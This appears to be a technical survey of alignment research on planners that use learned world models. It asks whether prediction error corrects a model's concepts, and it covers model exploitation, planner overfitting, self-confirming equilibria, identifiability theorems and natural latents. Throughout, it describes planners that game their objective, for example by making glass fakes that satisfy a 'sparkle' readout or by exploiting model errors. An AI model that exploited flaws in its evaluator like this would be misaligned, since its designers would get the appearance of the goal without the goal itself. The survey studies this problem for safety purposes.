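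Turner's answer doesn't apply to a planner like PlaNet. Its suggestions start out random, so they don't draw on any experience of pursuing real diamonds, which might otherwise keep the search among sensible plans. Even an agent with such experience might not stay as Turner describes it. One commenter argued that people in unfamiliar situations can work out what their habits were for and then pursue that goal deliberately. A capable AI might do the same, and it would then run a full search for plans that satisfy its explicit version of the goal.

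Steven Byrnes thought the problem came from using a simple grader that is never updated and is applied to an enormous range of plans. It also judges plans only by their outcomes, so it can't take into account that a plan seems "sketchy". A grader that compared each plan with a billion graded examples would still work if it lost a few of them, much as Turner's candy-lover can lose a habit. Like Shah, Byrnes thought that giving the AI its own concept of a diamond only moves the problem. If that concept differs from the designer's, the AI may regard a plan as a clever way to make diamonds when the designer would consider it a loophole.

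Turner later clarified that he objected only to agents whose main or only aim is a high grade, so someone who picks the most fun of five plans for the day is not an example. A planner with a single readout fits his description, because its only aim is to raise the readout's score.

Byrnes's condition that the grader is never updated matters most to the argument that prediction error corrects concepts. If training keeps changing the concept, an error that a plan exploits now may later disappear. But the concept stays fixed during each search, so training can respond only after the planner has carried out a faulty plan. Retraining may also leave the concept unchanged, as it did with the "sparkle" readout in the box example.

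## Whether correction reaches the states the planner seeks, and in time

More footage can't correct a "sparkle" readout if the camera records nothing but sparkle. The model's mistake about the crushed ice on the SmartVault's pedestal was different, because the puddle contradicted the model's forecast. Defenders of prediction error have their strongest case with mistakes like this, which ordinary observations can reveal. But correcting one requires the planner to reach a state where the model is wrong and someone to retrain the model on what happened there, preferably before the mistake does serious harm.

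### Plans that work only in the model

In model exploitation, the planner picks a plan because the model is wrong about it. Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, found an example in models that learned from images, when they let the search adjust the predicted states along a route as well as the actions. The search could take a state far from the goal, change its numbers very slightly, and get the model to predict arrival at the goal in one step with the action set to zero. The new numbers didn't correspond to any real shortcut. Psenka and colleagues compare this to the tiny changes that make an image classifier mislabel a picture.

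A search that adjusts only actions can go wrong too. In *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, Pham and Bera (2026) traced one search on PushT, a task where a disc must push a T-shaped block into a target position. The planner used LeWorldModel and tried to reduce the predicted distance to the goal. For an expert's actions, the model predicted a distance of 4.75. The search lowered this to 4.40, but its actions moved further and further from the expert's, and the largest became 2.32 times the size of the expert's largest.

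Pham and Bera then changed only the planner. The new planner starts from actions like those in the recordings, keeps its final plan within the permitted range, and checks each plan with a second readout that estimates the physical state. Average success on four tasks rose from 77.5% to 94.8%. The second readout was trained on measurements of the simulated state, so some of the gain may come from information the original planner didn't have.

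Researchers knew about this weakness well before the current models. Talvitie (2017), in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, described a model of a shooting game that could predict everything on the screen except how the targets' bullseyes moved. Its one-step error was the lowest possible for a model of its kind. But when it made predictions from its own predictions, the small mistakes produced pictures unlike any in its training data, and within a few steps it predicted that the targets would vanish. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, called behaviour that exploits a model's errors "planner overfitting". They reduced it by restricting the planner, for example by giving less weight to distant rewards or making it act at random some of the time. In small test worlds, a moderate restriction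 worked best, and models trained on more data needed less.

A failed plan is not always a case of exploitation, since the planner may have missed a good plan. To tell the two apart, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026, *Search or Scoring?*) took a known solution to each task the planner failed and rated it with the planner's own score. The search was at fault if the known solution scored better than every candidate the planner had tried, and the scoring was at fault if any of those candidates scored better.

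The planner scores a plan by how close its predicted outcome comes to a picture of the goal. When it used DINO-WM, a world model that predicts the features a pretrained vision network extracts from images, 29 of 34 failures on PushT came from the search. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks such as opening a door, the known solution never got the better score. When Jia and colleagues applied the same score to the outcomes the simulator produced, a randomly chosen success scored better than a randomly chosen failure 94% of the time. On predicted outcomes the figure was 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The Metaworld score was therefore sound and the predictions were wrong, an error that running a plan can reveal.

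Jia and colleagues also found that a search four times as large brought real outcomes closer to the goal only where the search had caused the failure. This may be why earlier experiments on longer searches had conflicting results. On new Metaworld tasks, averaging the most relevant recorded demonstrations without using the model solved 127 of 168, while using the model to choose among them solved at most 87. The type of failure can change within a task, however. When the goal was twice as far away, half of DINO-WM's failures on PushT became scoring failures.

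### How much a wrong prediction can cost

You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, put a limit on how badly such errors can mislead a planner. Let D be a plan's true cost, meaning how far from the goal it really ends, and let D̂ be the cost that the model predicts. If the two differ by at most g for every plan the planner considers, then

D(chosen plan) − D(best plan) ≤ 2g

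The reasoning is the same as for a readout that is off by at most ε, which can lead the planner to choose a plan up to 2ε worse than the best one. Suppose the best plan has a true loss of 1 and a predicted loss of 3.1, while a second plan has a true loss of 5 and a predicted loss of 3. The planner chooses the second plan and does worse by 4, close to the limit of 4.2, twice the largest error of 2.1.

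Both errors contributed to that loss. In You et al.'s inequality for the planner's shortfall, the depth of the deepest hole (their term for an underestimated cost) is added to the amount by which the model overestimates the cost of the best plan. Overestimates therefore matter too, although the paper says that only underestimates affect the shortfall. If the model had predicted 6 for the best plan and the correct 5 for the other, the planner would have lost the same 4 even though neither cost was underestimated.

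The size of g depends on where the plans lead. The latent states that the data produce make up what You and colleagues call the data manifold. Training keeps the error small there, but a plan can lead off the manifold, where a model that is perfect on every recorded state could be wrong by any amount. For a simplified case, in which the model is linear and its error grows steadily with distance from the manifold, their results limit the shortfall to

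2G × (e + L × r)

Here e is the error on the manifold, r is the furthest a plan gets from it, L is how fast the error grows with that distance, and G measures how errors build up over the steps of the plan. With G = 5, e = 0.01, L = 10 and r = 0.1, the limit is 10.1. Further training that reduced e to zero would lower the limit only to 10.

You et al. checked this on artificial systems that fit their assumptions. The shortfall was zero when plans stayed on the manifold and rose to 11.9 in the worst case they tried. The formula's upper limit for that case was 564, which is much too loose to certify a particular plan as safe.

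Like the earlier guarantees, this theorem covers wrong predictions but not a readout that represents the wrong thing. D and D̂ are both distances in the latent space, so they agree for a glass copy whose embedding is exactly as predicted.

### Better predictions and worse control

You et al. also trained models on PushT and on TwoRoom, a navigation task. They compared each model's success rate with its validation error, which is its prediction error on expert recordings held out of training. The two were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.024, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Three PushT models had similar validation errors, between 0.0089 and 0.0103, but succeeded in 78%, 84% and 92% of attempts.

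Success correlated much more strongly with a different measure, which compares predicted paths with real ones in states that the planner's candidate actions can reach (rank correlation 0.62). This is encouraging for defenders of prediction error, because the measure also checks predictions against what really happens, but only in states that matter to the planner. Neither correlation is very secure, because You et al. trained three models per setting and say that five would be needed to establish the differences. All the models also had low validation errors, so the near-zero correlation doesn't mean that a badly trained model would plan just as well.

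In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) saw a planner fail while its world model's predictions improved. They used LunarLander, a simulated game in which a spacecraft has to touch down gently on a pad, and trained the world model on 872 recorded flights by two human pilots, including crashes. Every five passes through the data, they tested a planner that used the model. In one run, the planner's average score peaked at 153 after about 310 passes and collapsed after 380, while the validation loss kept improving.

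The collapse occurred in five of eight runs with identical code. One random seed led to a collapse on one type of graphics card but not on another. Smolyanskiy and Shock had claimed that a measurement based on the model and the recorded data could predict the collapse, but they withdrew the claim after more runs. They then screened 108 other statistics. None passed their significance test, and the most promising one failed on new runs. They concluded that on this task the planner has to be tested in actual flights.

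Their checks don't confirm that model exploitation, the obvious explanation, caused the collapse. The planner's imagined flights stayed about as close to the training data in collapsing runs as in healthy ones, although this check stopped before the spacecraft touched the ground. The model badly underestimated the penalty for crashing, predicting only 7 to 10 points instead of 100. But it did so in healthy runs too, so this error alone can't explain the collapse.

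Both studies used fixed training data, so a planner's failures never became training examples. The defenders' argument is about cases where those failures are added to the training data.

### Retraining on what the plans really did

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* tests that step. The experiments start with a DINO-WM model trained on expert recordings. A planner searches for actions that lead from the start of a recorded route to its end. A simulator runs those actions, and the model trains on the states they actually produce. Repeating this is a form of data aggregation, the method behind Ross and Bagnell's guarantee. The vision network stays frozen, as in V-JEPA 2, so retraining changes only the predictions.

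The same experiments include a second method, adversarial training, which doesn't run any plans. It slightly alters recorded states and actions in the direction that most increases the model's error, then trains the model to predict the original outcome from the altered versions. The table gives percentage success rates on PushT and two navigation tasks, PointMaze and Wall, when the planner could observe a plan's result and replan. The gradient planner follows the slope of the score, and the sampling planner works like PlaNet's.

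| Task and planner | Original model | Retrained on plans' real outcomes | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT, gradient | 76 | 76 | 92 |
| PushT, sampling | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze, gradient | 68 | 88 | 94 |
| PointMaze, sampling | 90 | 96 | 98 |
| Wall, gradient | 80 | 80 | 94 |
| Wall, sampling | 82 | 90 | 94 |

Retraining on real outcomes raised success in three of these six comparisons and left it unchanged in the others. The results were less consistent when the planner carried out a single plan without replanning. The sampling planner improved from 78% to 90% on PushT but fell from 90% to 62% on PointMaze. One possible reason is that the new training data came from a gradient planner, and a sampling planner may seek out different states.

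On PushT, the original model's predictions were worse along the planner's routes than along the expert's. Retraining removed that gap, so feedback corrected the predictions where the planner went, but neither planner in the table became more successful on PushT. The paper's main gains, of 18, 20 and 30 percentage points, came from adversarial training, which used no new observations. It appears to help by making the score vary more smoothly across plans, which makes good plans easier for a gradient planner to find.

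A low success rate can also come from the way the planner scores plans, even if the model is good. Vesessook and Yang (2026), in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, studied planners that look several steps ahead but carry out only the first few before planning again. Such a planner usually scores the state at the end of the full plan, even though it never carries out the whole plan. Scoring the state at the point where it will replan fixed the failures on PushT and TwoRoom. On a deceptive version of TwoRoom with a distant door, the best scoring method of this general kind still achieved only 26.5% success, but giving the planner intermediate waypoints raised success to between 78.8% and 92.7%. Collecting more data to improve the model might not have fixed these failures.

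High success rates can also mislead, because a planner that replans often can do well even if its score is bad at picking plans. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, found that planning succeeded in 91% of PointMaze episodes, although the top-scoring plan at the end of a search was no more likely to work than a random candidate. They attribute the success partly to a wide search and partly to replanning from new observations.

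### False hopes and false fears

Retraining can correct the forecast for a plan only if the data include something relevant to it, and a planner mostly gathers data about plans it rates highly. Suppose a system chooses every night between three ways of protecting a diamond, and gets a new diamond whenever it loses one:

| Plan | True success rate | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lock it in the vault | 90% | 90% |
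| Move it to a second safe | 99% | 50% |
| Bury it in the garden | 20% | 95% |

The planner begins with the garden. Suppose the model updates its estimates by counting results, and the 95% has the same weight as 190 successes in 200 tries. Its estimate for the garden will then fall below 90% after about 15 nights, and the diamond will be gone at the end of about 12 of them. If the 95% had the weight of only 20 tries, two failures would be enough to bring the estimate below 90%.

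After that, the planner locks the diamond in the vault every night. Its forecast for the vault is right, and its average loss of about 0.33 nats is the lowest possible for a vault that works 90% of the time. It never tries the second safe, so its 50% estimate for that safe is never corrected. The system keeps losing one diamond in ten, although using the second safe would reduce that to one in a hundred.

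A neural network doesn't keep a separate count for each plan, so experience with the vault might change its estimate for the safe. That could remove the false fear or make it worse. But the planner generally tends to work through the plans its model overrates and avoid those it underrates. The longer this goes on, the more of the remaining errors will be false fears.

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) formalizes this situation for games with several players. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct along the path that play takes. Beliefs about what would happen off that path can be wrong, and they stay wrong however often the game is repeated, because players never see anything that contradicts them. Nash equilibrium, the usual standard in game theory, is stricter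 because each strategy must be a best response to the others' actual strategies.

The diamond system fits the definition if the world takes the place of the other players. Locking the vault is the best plan according to the system's model, and the model correctly predicts what happens when the system does so. We should expect low prediction error in such an equilibrium, so we can't use it to tell whether the system has settled on a good plan or a mediocre one.

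Conditions on the players' beliefs do not easily rule out bad outcomes of this kind. Levine and Fudenberg stated a theorem that under certain conditions, including one they called consistency, a self-confirming equilibrium must have the same outcome as some Nash equilibrium. Kamada (2010) disproved it with a counterexample in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*.

*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) compares this problem with Robert Lucas's warning that a government may adopt a new policy because it wrongly expects people to go on behaving as they did under the old one. Once the policy is in force, the results show the mistake, as they did with the garden. But a government that wrongly fears a good policy doesn't adopt it, so it may stay in a bad equilibrium forever unless it experiments enough with alternatives.

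Deliberate exploration can supply the missing observations. Suppose the system uses the second safe on one random night in a hundred, and gives its 50% estimate only as much weight as one success in two tries. After nine successes, the estimate will pass 90% and the planner will switch to the second safe. This would take around 900 nights, and the experiments would not worsen the results, because the second safe is in fact the better plan.

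Random sampling will rarely find a good plan that needs many unusual moves in a row, and neither will adding random noise to the actions, as PlaNet does. A planner can search more efficiently by treating unfamiliar states as promising until it has visited them. It may then overestimate states that it would otherwise have underestimated and avoided, but it corrects these errors by visiting the states. Arumugam and colleagues describe earlier work on agents of this kind, which seek out unfamiliar parts of the environment that might be rewarding.

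Exploration does harm when the fear of an unfamiliar plan was justified. An optimistic planner in charge of a diamond would have to try each unfamiliar plan at least once, including the ones that lose the diamond.

### Fixed weights and acts that nobody can undo

If the weights stay fixed after deployment, even a planner that explores can correct only its estimate of the present situation. Correcting that estimate can still help a great deal. In the DINO-WM experiments from *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, the gradient planner solved 10% of the Wall tasks when it carried out one plan and 80% when it could observe the result and plan again. The weights were the same both times, though part of the gain may come from having more moves.

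With fixed weights, however, the same mistake can recur. A system that put crushed ice on the pedestal would detect the puddle and might put the diamond back. The next evening it could choose ice again, because its model would still predict that ice glitters until morning. A model whose latent state carries over from one night to the next might retain information about the puddle and predict better, but only if it had been trained to use that information.

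Regular retraining avoids this repetition, but the correction still comes after the act. Fröhlich, Zeilinger and colleagues (2021), in *On-Policy Model Errors in Reinforcement Learning*, show why in an inequality about replacing an old policy with one that looks better in the model:

true gain ≥ predicted gain − error about the new policy − error about the old policy

Each error is the difference between a policy's value in the model and its value in the world. Running the old policy supplies data that can reduce its error. When the system switches, it has no data from the new policy, so the new policy's error depends on how well the model generalises. If the model predicts a gain of 5 but is wrong by 1 about the old policy and by 8 about the new one, the switch could reduce the value in the world by 4. The system would find this out by running the new policy and incurring the loss.

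Fröhlich and colleagues correct the model's predictions with recorded outcomes, which reduces its error on the old policy. The corrections also help with actions close to the recorded ones. For the new policy in general, Fröhlich and colleagues assume that the model generalises well enough.

Much of the work on learning from a planner's own mistakes also assumes that the system can start again. Talvitie's algorithm, which builds on Ross and Bagnell's, must be able to reset the world to its starting conditions and to the states it uses for exploration. LunarLander starts a new flight after every crash, and DINO-WM's faulty plans ran in a simulator, where they broke nothing. The diamond system got a new diamond after each of its 12 or so losses in the garden. With only one diamond, it would have had an 80% chance of losing it on the first night, before its forecast could improve.

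When an act can't be undone, designers can make the planner less likely to choose plans that lead away from its data. You et al. suggest adding a penalty to a plan's predicted cost that grows with the plan's distance from the data manifold. If the system had never buried anything, a heavy enough penalty would have stopped it from burying the diamond in the garden. The same penalty could also have kept the diamond out of the second safe, and the planner would then never have gathered the observations that show that safe is better.

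A simulator lets the planner make its first mistakes where they do little harm, which eases this conflict between caution and exploration. But the simulator can correct only errors it doesn't share with the planner's model. If neither includes the neighbour's dog, burying the diamond may work every time in simulation and fail in the real garden.

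## Conditions under which predicting observations recovers the true variables

Even if retraining makes a world model predict every observation as well as any model could, its latent variables may still differ from the variables that produced the observations. Statisticians call this the problem of identifiability and have studied it mostly without planners in mind. Their theorems give exact conditions under which the two sets of variables must match, and a planner can break several of these conditions.

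### What counts as recovering a variable

In the strictest sense, a model is identifiable if two settings of its parameters can give the observations the same probabilities only by being the same setting:

p_θ(x) = p_θ′(x) for every x ⟹ θ = θ′

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, call recovering the true variables exactly very hard in deep latent-variable models. Most theorems therefore aim for the weaker result that any two models that fit the data equally well differ only by a relabelling from a short list. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, illustrate a harmless relabelling with a robot that pushes a red block and a blue block around a table. Two models can store the blocks in opposite slots and still make the same predictions and decisions.

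A permutation changes only the order of the variables. A scaling changes a variable's units, and perhaps its sign. A rotation turns all the axes together, so each new variable is a mixture of old ones. An affine map can stretch, mix and shift the variables.

How much harm these ambiguities do depends on the readout. A designer looking for "diamond" can handle permutation and scaling by checking variables one at a time against a few known cases, though missing a change of sign would make the planner destroy diamonds. After a rotation, there may be no single variable that represents diamonds, but some weighted sum still does, and the designer can estimate the weights from labelled examples that include both diamonds and fakes. If the theorem recovers the true variables only up to an arbitrary invertible map, the right readout could be almost any function of the latent state.

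### Two variables that the data cannot separate

Imagine a tray that holds a mixture of diamond dust and ground glass. Let d and g be the two amounts, each measured from its average in units of its usual spread. They vary independently, and each follows a standard normal distribution. The sensor readings depend on d and g in some complicated way. Now define

u = (d + g)/√2 and v = (d − g)/√2

Like d and g, u and v are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution. A model built on u and v can compute d = (u + v)/√2 and g = (u − v)/√2 before predicting the readings, so it gives every reading the same probability as a model built on d and g.

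The choice affects what a planner does when it tries to raise the first variable. Adding two units of diamond raises u by 1.41, while adding three units of glass raises it by 2.12. A planner with both options therefore adds glass, and the model predicts the readings correctly.

If two independent variables are normally distributed with the same spread, their joint distribution looks the same after any rotation, so rotated mixtures of them fit the readings equally well. When the readings are a linear mixture of independent variables, independent component analysis (ICA) can recover the variables as long as at most one is normal, as *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020) notes. But Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that when the mixture is nonlinear, independence alone doesn't determine the variables.

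Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a more explicit version in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. For any two or more independent variables with a probability density, infinitely many invertible maps leave the joint distribution unchanged while making every new variable depend on every old one. For two variables spread evenly between 0 and 1, one such map converts each to the standard normal value at the same percentile, rotates the pair by 45 degrees, and converts back. The pair (0.84, 0.50) becomes (1, 0), then (0.71, 0.71), and finally (0.76, 0.76). The new variables are again independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

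Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods meant to give each factor of variation its own variable. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels. They leave open the possibility that real data has structure that a learner with suitable built-in biases could exploit. Their theorem and experiments treat each image separately, but a world model receives sequences of observations and the actions taken. This extra information can rule out many relabellings.

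### What a change of conditions reveals

Suppose a new supplier doubles the standard deviation of the amount of diamond in the tray on some days, so that its variance is 4 instead of 1. On those days u and v have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they are no longer independent. A model that must use independent variables on both kinds of day can't use u and v. But if the supplier changes only the average amount of diamond, u and v stay independent, so the rotation can't be detected from the data.

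Khemakhem and colleagues' theorem generalises this example. It requires a second observed variable that marks the condition, such as a class label, the time or the previous data points. The latent variables must be independent within each condition and follow distributions from the exponential family, a broad class, and the conditions must differ in enough ways. Different latent states must produce different observations, apart from noise. Any model of this form that fits the data perfectly then recovers the latent variables up to a transformation of each one and a linear mixing. If the conditions change more than just the latent variables' averages, the mixing often reduces to a permutation.

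The proof compares the probability of the same observation under two conditions. The decoder contributes the same factor to both, so it cancels in their ratio. What remains is how much more likely the latent state is under one condition than the other, and any two models that fit must agree on that. In the tray example, the logarithm of the ratio is

ln p(d, g | new supplier) − ln p(d, g | old supplier) = ⅜d² − ln 2

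The glass variable, g, drops out of the comparison, so the comparison identifies the diamond variable up to its sign. A third condition that changed the spread of g would identify g in the same way.

*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) had used the same kind of information to train a classifier. The classifier learns to distinguish real pairs of observation and condition from pairs with shuffled conditions, which requires learning how the latent distribution changes with the condition. Later theorems need no separate marker of the condition. *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (2021) gives conditions on how strongly each source depends on its own values at nearby times or places, and allows for noisy data. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution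 Matching* (2026) deals with models that predict the next latent state with normally distributed errors. If the encoder is invertible on the data and the predictor covers the latent space, the best solution matches the true variables up to an affine map, because a nonlinear relabelling would distort the error distribution.

A system that acts can create varied conditions for itself, which supports the case for prediction error. But a planner that has settled on locking the vault every night creates only one condition. A planner can also make the variables depend on each other. If it tops up the tray with glass whenever diamond dust runs short, d and g move in opposite directions, and the theorem no longer applies unless the marked condition accounts for this dependence.

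Fakes violate the requirement that different latent states produce different observations. If a diamond and a glass copy look identical to every sensor, no theorem of this kind can guarantee that the model has separate variables for them. The proof also assumes that the decoder is the same in every condition, so it fails if the planner tampers with a camera on some days and the observations don't show which days.

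### Conditions that nobody has tried

Even when these assumptions hold, the data determine the variables only for the conditions they cover. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) makes a related point about predictions, arguing that for any finite stretch of training data, infinitely many processes agree as closely as one likes on that stretch and differ by any amount beyond it. Its example is the sine function and a ninth-degree polynomial that approximates it. They differ by about 0.007 at π, but at 2π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 11.9.

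*Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) works out when agreement in the observed conditions must extend to new ones. This requires an assumption that relates the new conditions to the observed ones. Without it, a model that can assign any latent distribution to each condition could change its assignment for a new condition without affecting its fit.

In one version, the effect of a condition on the latent distribution is linear in some known description of that condition. For example, if each hour in a growth chamber shifts the average size of a diamond by the same amount, data for zero hours and one hour are enough to predict the average size after ten. If growth instead levels off after five hours, those data would look the same, but the prediction for ten hours would be wrong.

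Another version of the theorem covers combinations. Suppose a system can flip ten switches, and their effects on the log probability of a latent state involve at most two switches at a time. Then data from 56 conditions (all switches off, each switch alone, and each pair) are enough to determine the effects of all 1,024 combinations. The theorem doesn't cover interactions among three switches, which a planner may find as it searches through combinations.

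Yi and colleagues' results also require that every latent state remain possible under every condition, even if very unlikely. A planner that forces a variable to a fixed value breaks this requirement.

*Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) makes a stronger assumption about the decoder and a weaker one about the latent states. Each of many yes-or-no observations depends, through a fixed curve, on a weighted sum of the latent variables, which can have almost any distribution. Two models that fit equally well must then have nearly the same decoder, up to a rotation, for all latent states within any chosen distance of the origin. The difference between the decoders shrinks quickly as the number of observations grows, but the constant in the bound depends on the distance. The guarantee can cover rare states because the same curve applies in every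 state, which is a strong assumption for camera images.

### Joint-embedding models in a Gaussian world

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* gives a guarantee for LeJEPA, a joint-embedding method that trains an encoder to give similar embeddings to two views of the same scene, such as nearby video frames. As in LeWorldModel, a second loss term keeps the embeddings normally distributed, with equal spread in every direction.

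The theorem assumes that the world has N independent variables, each following a standard normal distribution, and that they change between views by

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) · noise

Each variable keeps a share ρ of its value and receives just enough fresh normal noise to keep its overall spread the same. If the embeddings have the required distribution and N dimensions, the average squared distance between the embeddings of two views is at least 2(1 − ρ)N. An encoder reaches this minimum only if its output is a rotation of the true variables, possibly with a reflection.

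The proof splits each output into a part that is linear in the true variables, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. The linear part has a correlation of ρ between the two views, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³. With ρ = 0.9, an output that is half linear and half quadratic has a correlation of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.855. A purely linear output has a correlation of 0.9, so any quadratic or higher part increases the loss.

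The paper also proves a converse, that among worlds with independent variables, additive noise and a distribution that stays the same over time, linear recovery is guaranteed only if the variables are normally distributed. When training ends slightly above the minimum loss, the average squared error of recovery is at most D + (ε + D)², where D grows with the excess loss and ε measures how far the covariance of the embeddings is from the intended one.

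The bound limits only the average squared error over the normal distribution, so the error can be large in rare states even though every state has some probability. A variable exceeds six standard deviations about once in a billion draws, so a squared error of 10,000 in those states would add only about 0.00001 to the average. The bound therefore gives no useful guarantee for a planner that pushes the variable that far.

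Goal-directed behaviour can also impair recovery of the true variables in ordinary states. The paper tests this on images of a simulated two-jointed arm. When the researchers sampled the joint angles from the normal process in the theorem, a linear function of the true angles explained up to 95% of the variance in the learned representation. When they used recordings of a trained policy, a linear function never explained more than about half. Those recordings violated several of the theorem's assumptions at once, so the experiment doesn't show which violation mattered most. The paper recommends training on exploration that resembles a random walk, because a goal-directed policy visits only a narrow range of states. Ross and Bagnell's guarantee requires data from the planner's own policy, so a designer who wants both accurate predictions and recovered variables may have to collect both kinds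 of data.

The real world also has far more variables than any encoder has outputs. In tests with eight true variables, an encoder with fewer than eight outputs recovered only about as many variables as it had outputs. Researchers don't yet know which variables an encoder keeps.

If the theorem's conditions hold, a planner whose objective doesn't change under rotation will choose the same plans in the learned space as in the true one. A readout fixed on a single variable, however, does change under rotation. *DSReg* offers a way to undo the rotation by looking for the rotation that leaves the fewest links between latent variables and sensors. Suppose the camera responds to diamond and glass, while a heat probe responds only to diamond. The true variables then have three links to the sensors. After a rotation that mixes them, both variables generally affect both sensors, which makes four links.

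This works only if no two variables affect exactly the same sensors. With only a camera, diamond and glass would each have a single link, and DSReg could not identify the correct rotation. The theorem also excludes effects that cancel exactly. If the camera responded to the sum d + g, then v = (d − g)/√2 would have no effect on it, and the rotated variables would have three links too. In the experiments, DSReg recovered individual variables almost perfectly when their links differed, but only the pair as a whole when their links were identical. All the tests used simulated or rendered data. A planner that made a fake pass the heat probe would be changing the links the method depends on.

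### What success under interventions implies

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, start from an agent's performance instead of its training loss. A causal model describes which events tend to occur together and what happens after an intervention, in which something outside the system sets a variable to a new value. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent that performs well under a wide enough range of interventions must have learned an approximately correct causal model.

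They model an environment as a network of variables, each with finitely many values, and a known utility that depends on the agent's decision and some of these variables. An intervention changes one or more variables by a rule that ignores the others, such as setting a variable to a fixed value, or is a random mixture of such changes. The agent knows which intervention was made. If it always decides optimally, then in almost all environments an outsider who sees its decisions can work out the causal links and probabilities of every variable upstream of the utility. When the agent's regret (its shortfall from the best expected utility) is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it.

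The proof relies on finding the mixture at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent earns 1 for accepting a diamond, loses 1 for accepting a fake, and gets 0 for rejecting a stone. Someone swaps the stone for glass with probability q. If the stone was originally a diamond with probability p, the agent now receives a diamond with probability (1 − q)p and should accept only while that is above one half. If an optimal agent switches to rejecting at q = 0.375, we can infer that p = 0.8. Richens and colleagues' 2025 theorem uses a similar switch between bets.

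This theorem covers unusual states by assuming that the agent already performs well in them. It doesn't show that ordinary training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data don't determine the causal model, the agent can't learn it and therefore can't adapt to all the interventions. They also cite the causal hierarchy theorem, which implies that data from passive observation are almost never enough to answer every question about interventions.

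The utility function also matters. If it depends on sparkle, then diamond and glass are both upstream, and a robust agent has to know how each produces sparkle, but it still pursues sparkle. The theorem also excludes decisions that affect the variables the utility depends on, so it doesn't cover most planning, although Richens and Everitt expect it to extend to such cases.

Kori and Russo state when a model's prediction of the outcome given an action matches the effect of that action. No variable missing from the model's state may influence both the action and the outcome, and every action must have some chance of occurring in each state. Suppose guards bolt a second door only after hearing that thieves are nearby, and the recordings show thefts on 10% of bolted nights and 1% of other nights. A model whose state omits the warnings can predict these rates correctly, but a planner using it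 would leave the door unbolted.

The planner's own data can correct this mistake, because the planner doesn't hear the warnings and uses its own latent state to decide when to bolt the door. This is another reason to learn from the planner's own actions. But, as with the second safe, the planner has to try bolting the door at least occasionally.

### Translating between two agents' latents

In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell ask when one agent's concept must be a function of another's. This question formalizes part of Wentworth's informal case for natural abstractions. Their two agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to a pair of observables, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables.

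Suppose a stone is inspected twice, each time with a scratch test. A latent variable mediates between the inspections if they are independent once its value is known, which means it accounts for everything they share. It is redundant if either inspection alone is enough to determine it. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it meets both conditions. The stone's material nearly meets them, because each inspection reveals the material and the remaining errors are independent.

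Their main theorem assumes that both agents' latents mediate. Alice can then be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever he uses, if and only if hers is natural. If hers is natural, it can be determined from either inspection alone. The two inspections therefore share that information, and Bob's latent must contain whatever they share. Conversely, if Alice's latent is a function of any latent Bob might use, it must be a function of the whole record of either inspection, since he could use either record as his latent.

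The result still holds approximately when errors are small. Suppose half the stones are glass and each inspection identifies the material correctly 99 times in 100, which leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the material. If Bob's latent mediates exactly, knowing it leaves at most twice that uncertainty, about 0.16 bits, compared with 1 bit without any information about the stone.

The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but doesn't provide it or limit its length. Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell also say agents would still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents.

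The translation is also guaranteed only on the distribution where the agents agree. In the box example, "diamond" and "sparkle" translate perfectly into each other until a planner starts making glass copies. If both inspections consist only of photographs, "sparkle" remains natural but "diamond" doesn't, because no photograph shows whether the diamond is real. The guarantee then covers "sparkle" and not "diamond", which is the concept the designer wanted.

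Agents whose predictions differ slightly can have very different natural latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel that carries a million bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and a second is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, so about 50 bits of evidence would change either agent's mind. But the first agent's natural latent contains a million bits of information, while the second's contains none.

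A strong search can reach fifty bits, which means finding outcomes that random behaviour would produce only about once in 10¹⁵ tries. If the planner's concept is natural only when such an outcome doesn't occur, the search can lead the planner to states where the translation doesn't hold.

A reader of the post replied that a realistic agent would keep the two hypotheses apart and form separate concepts for each. The post also suggests a partial fix: constructing the latents in a particular way that limits how much their predictions about the observables differ. This limit loosens as the number of observables grows.

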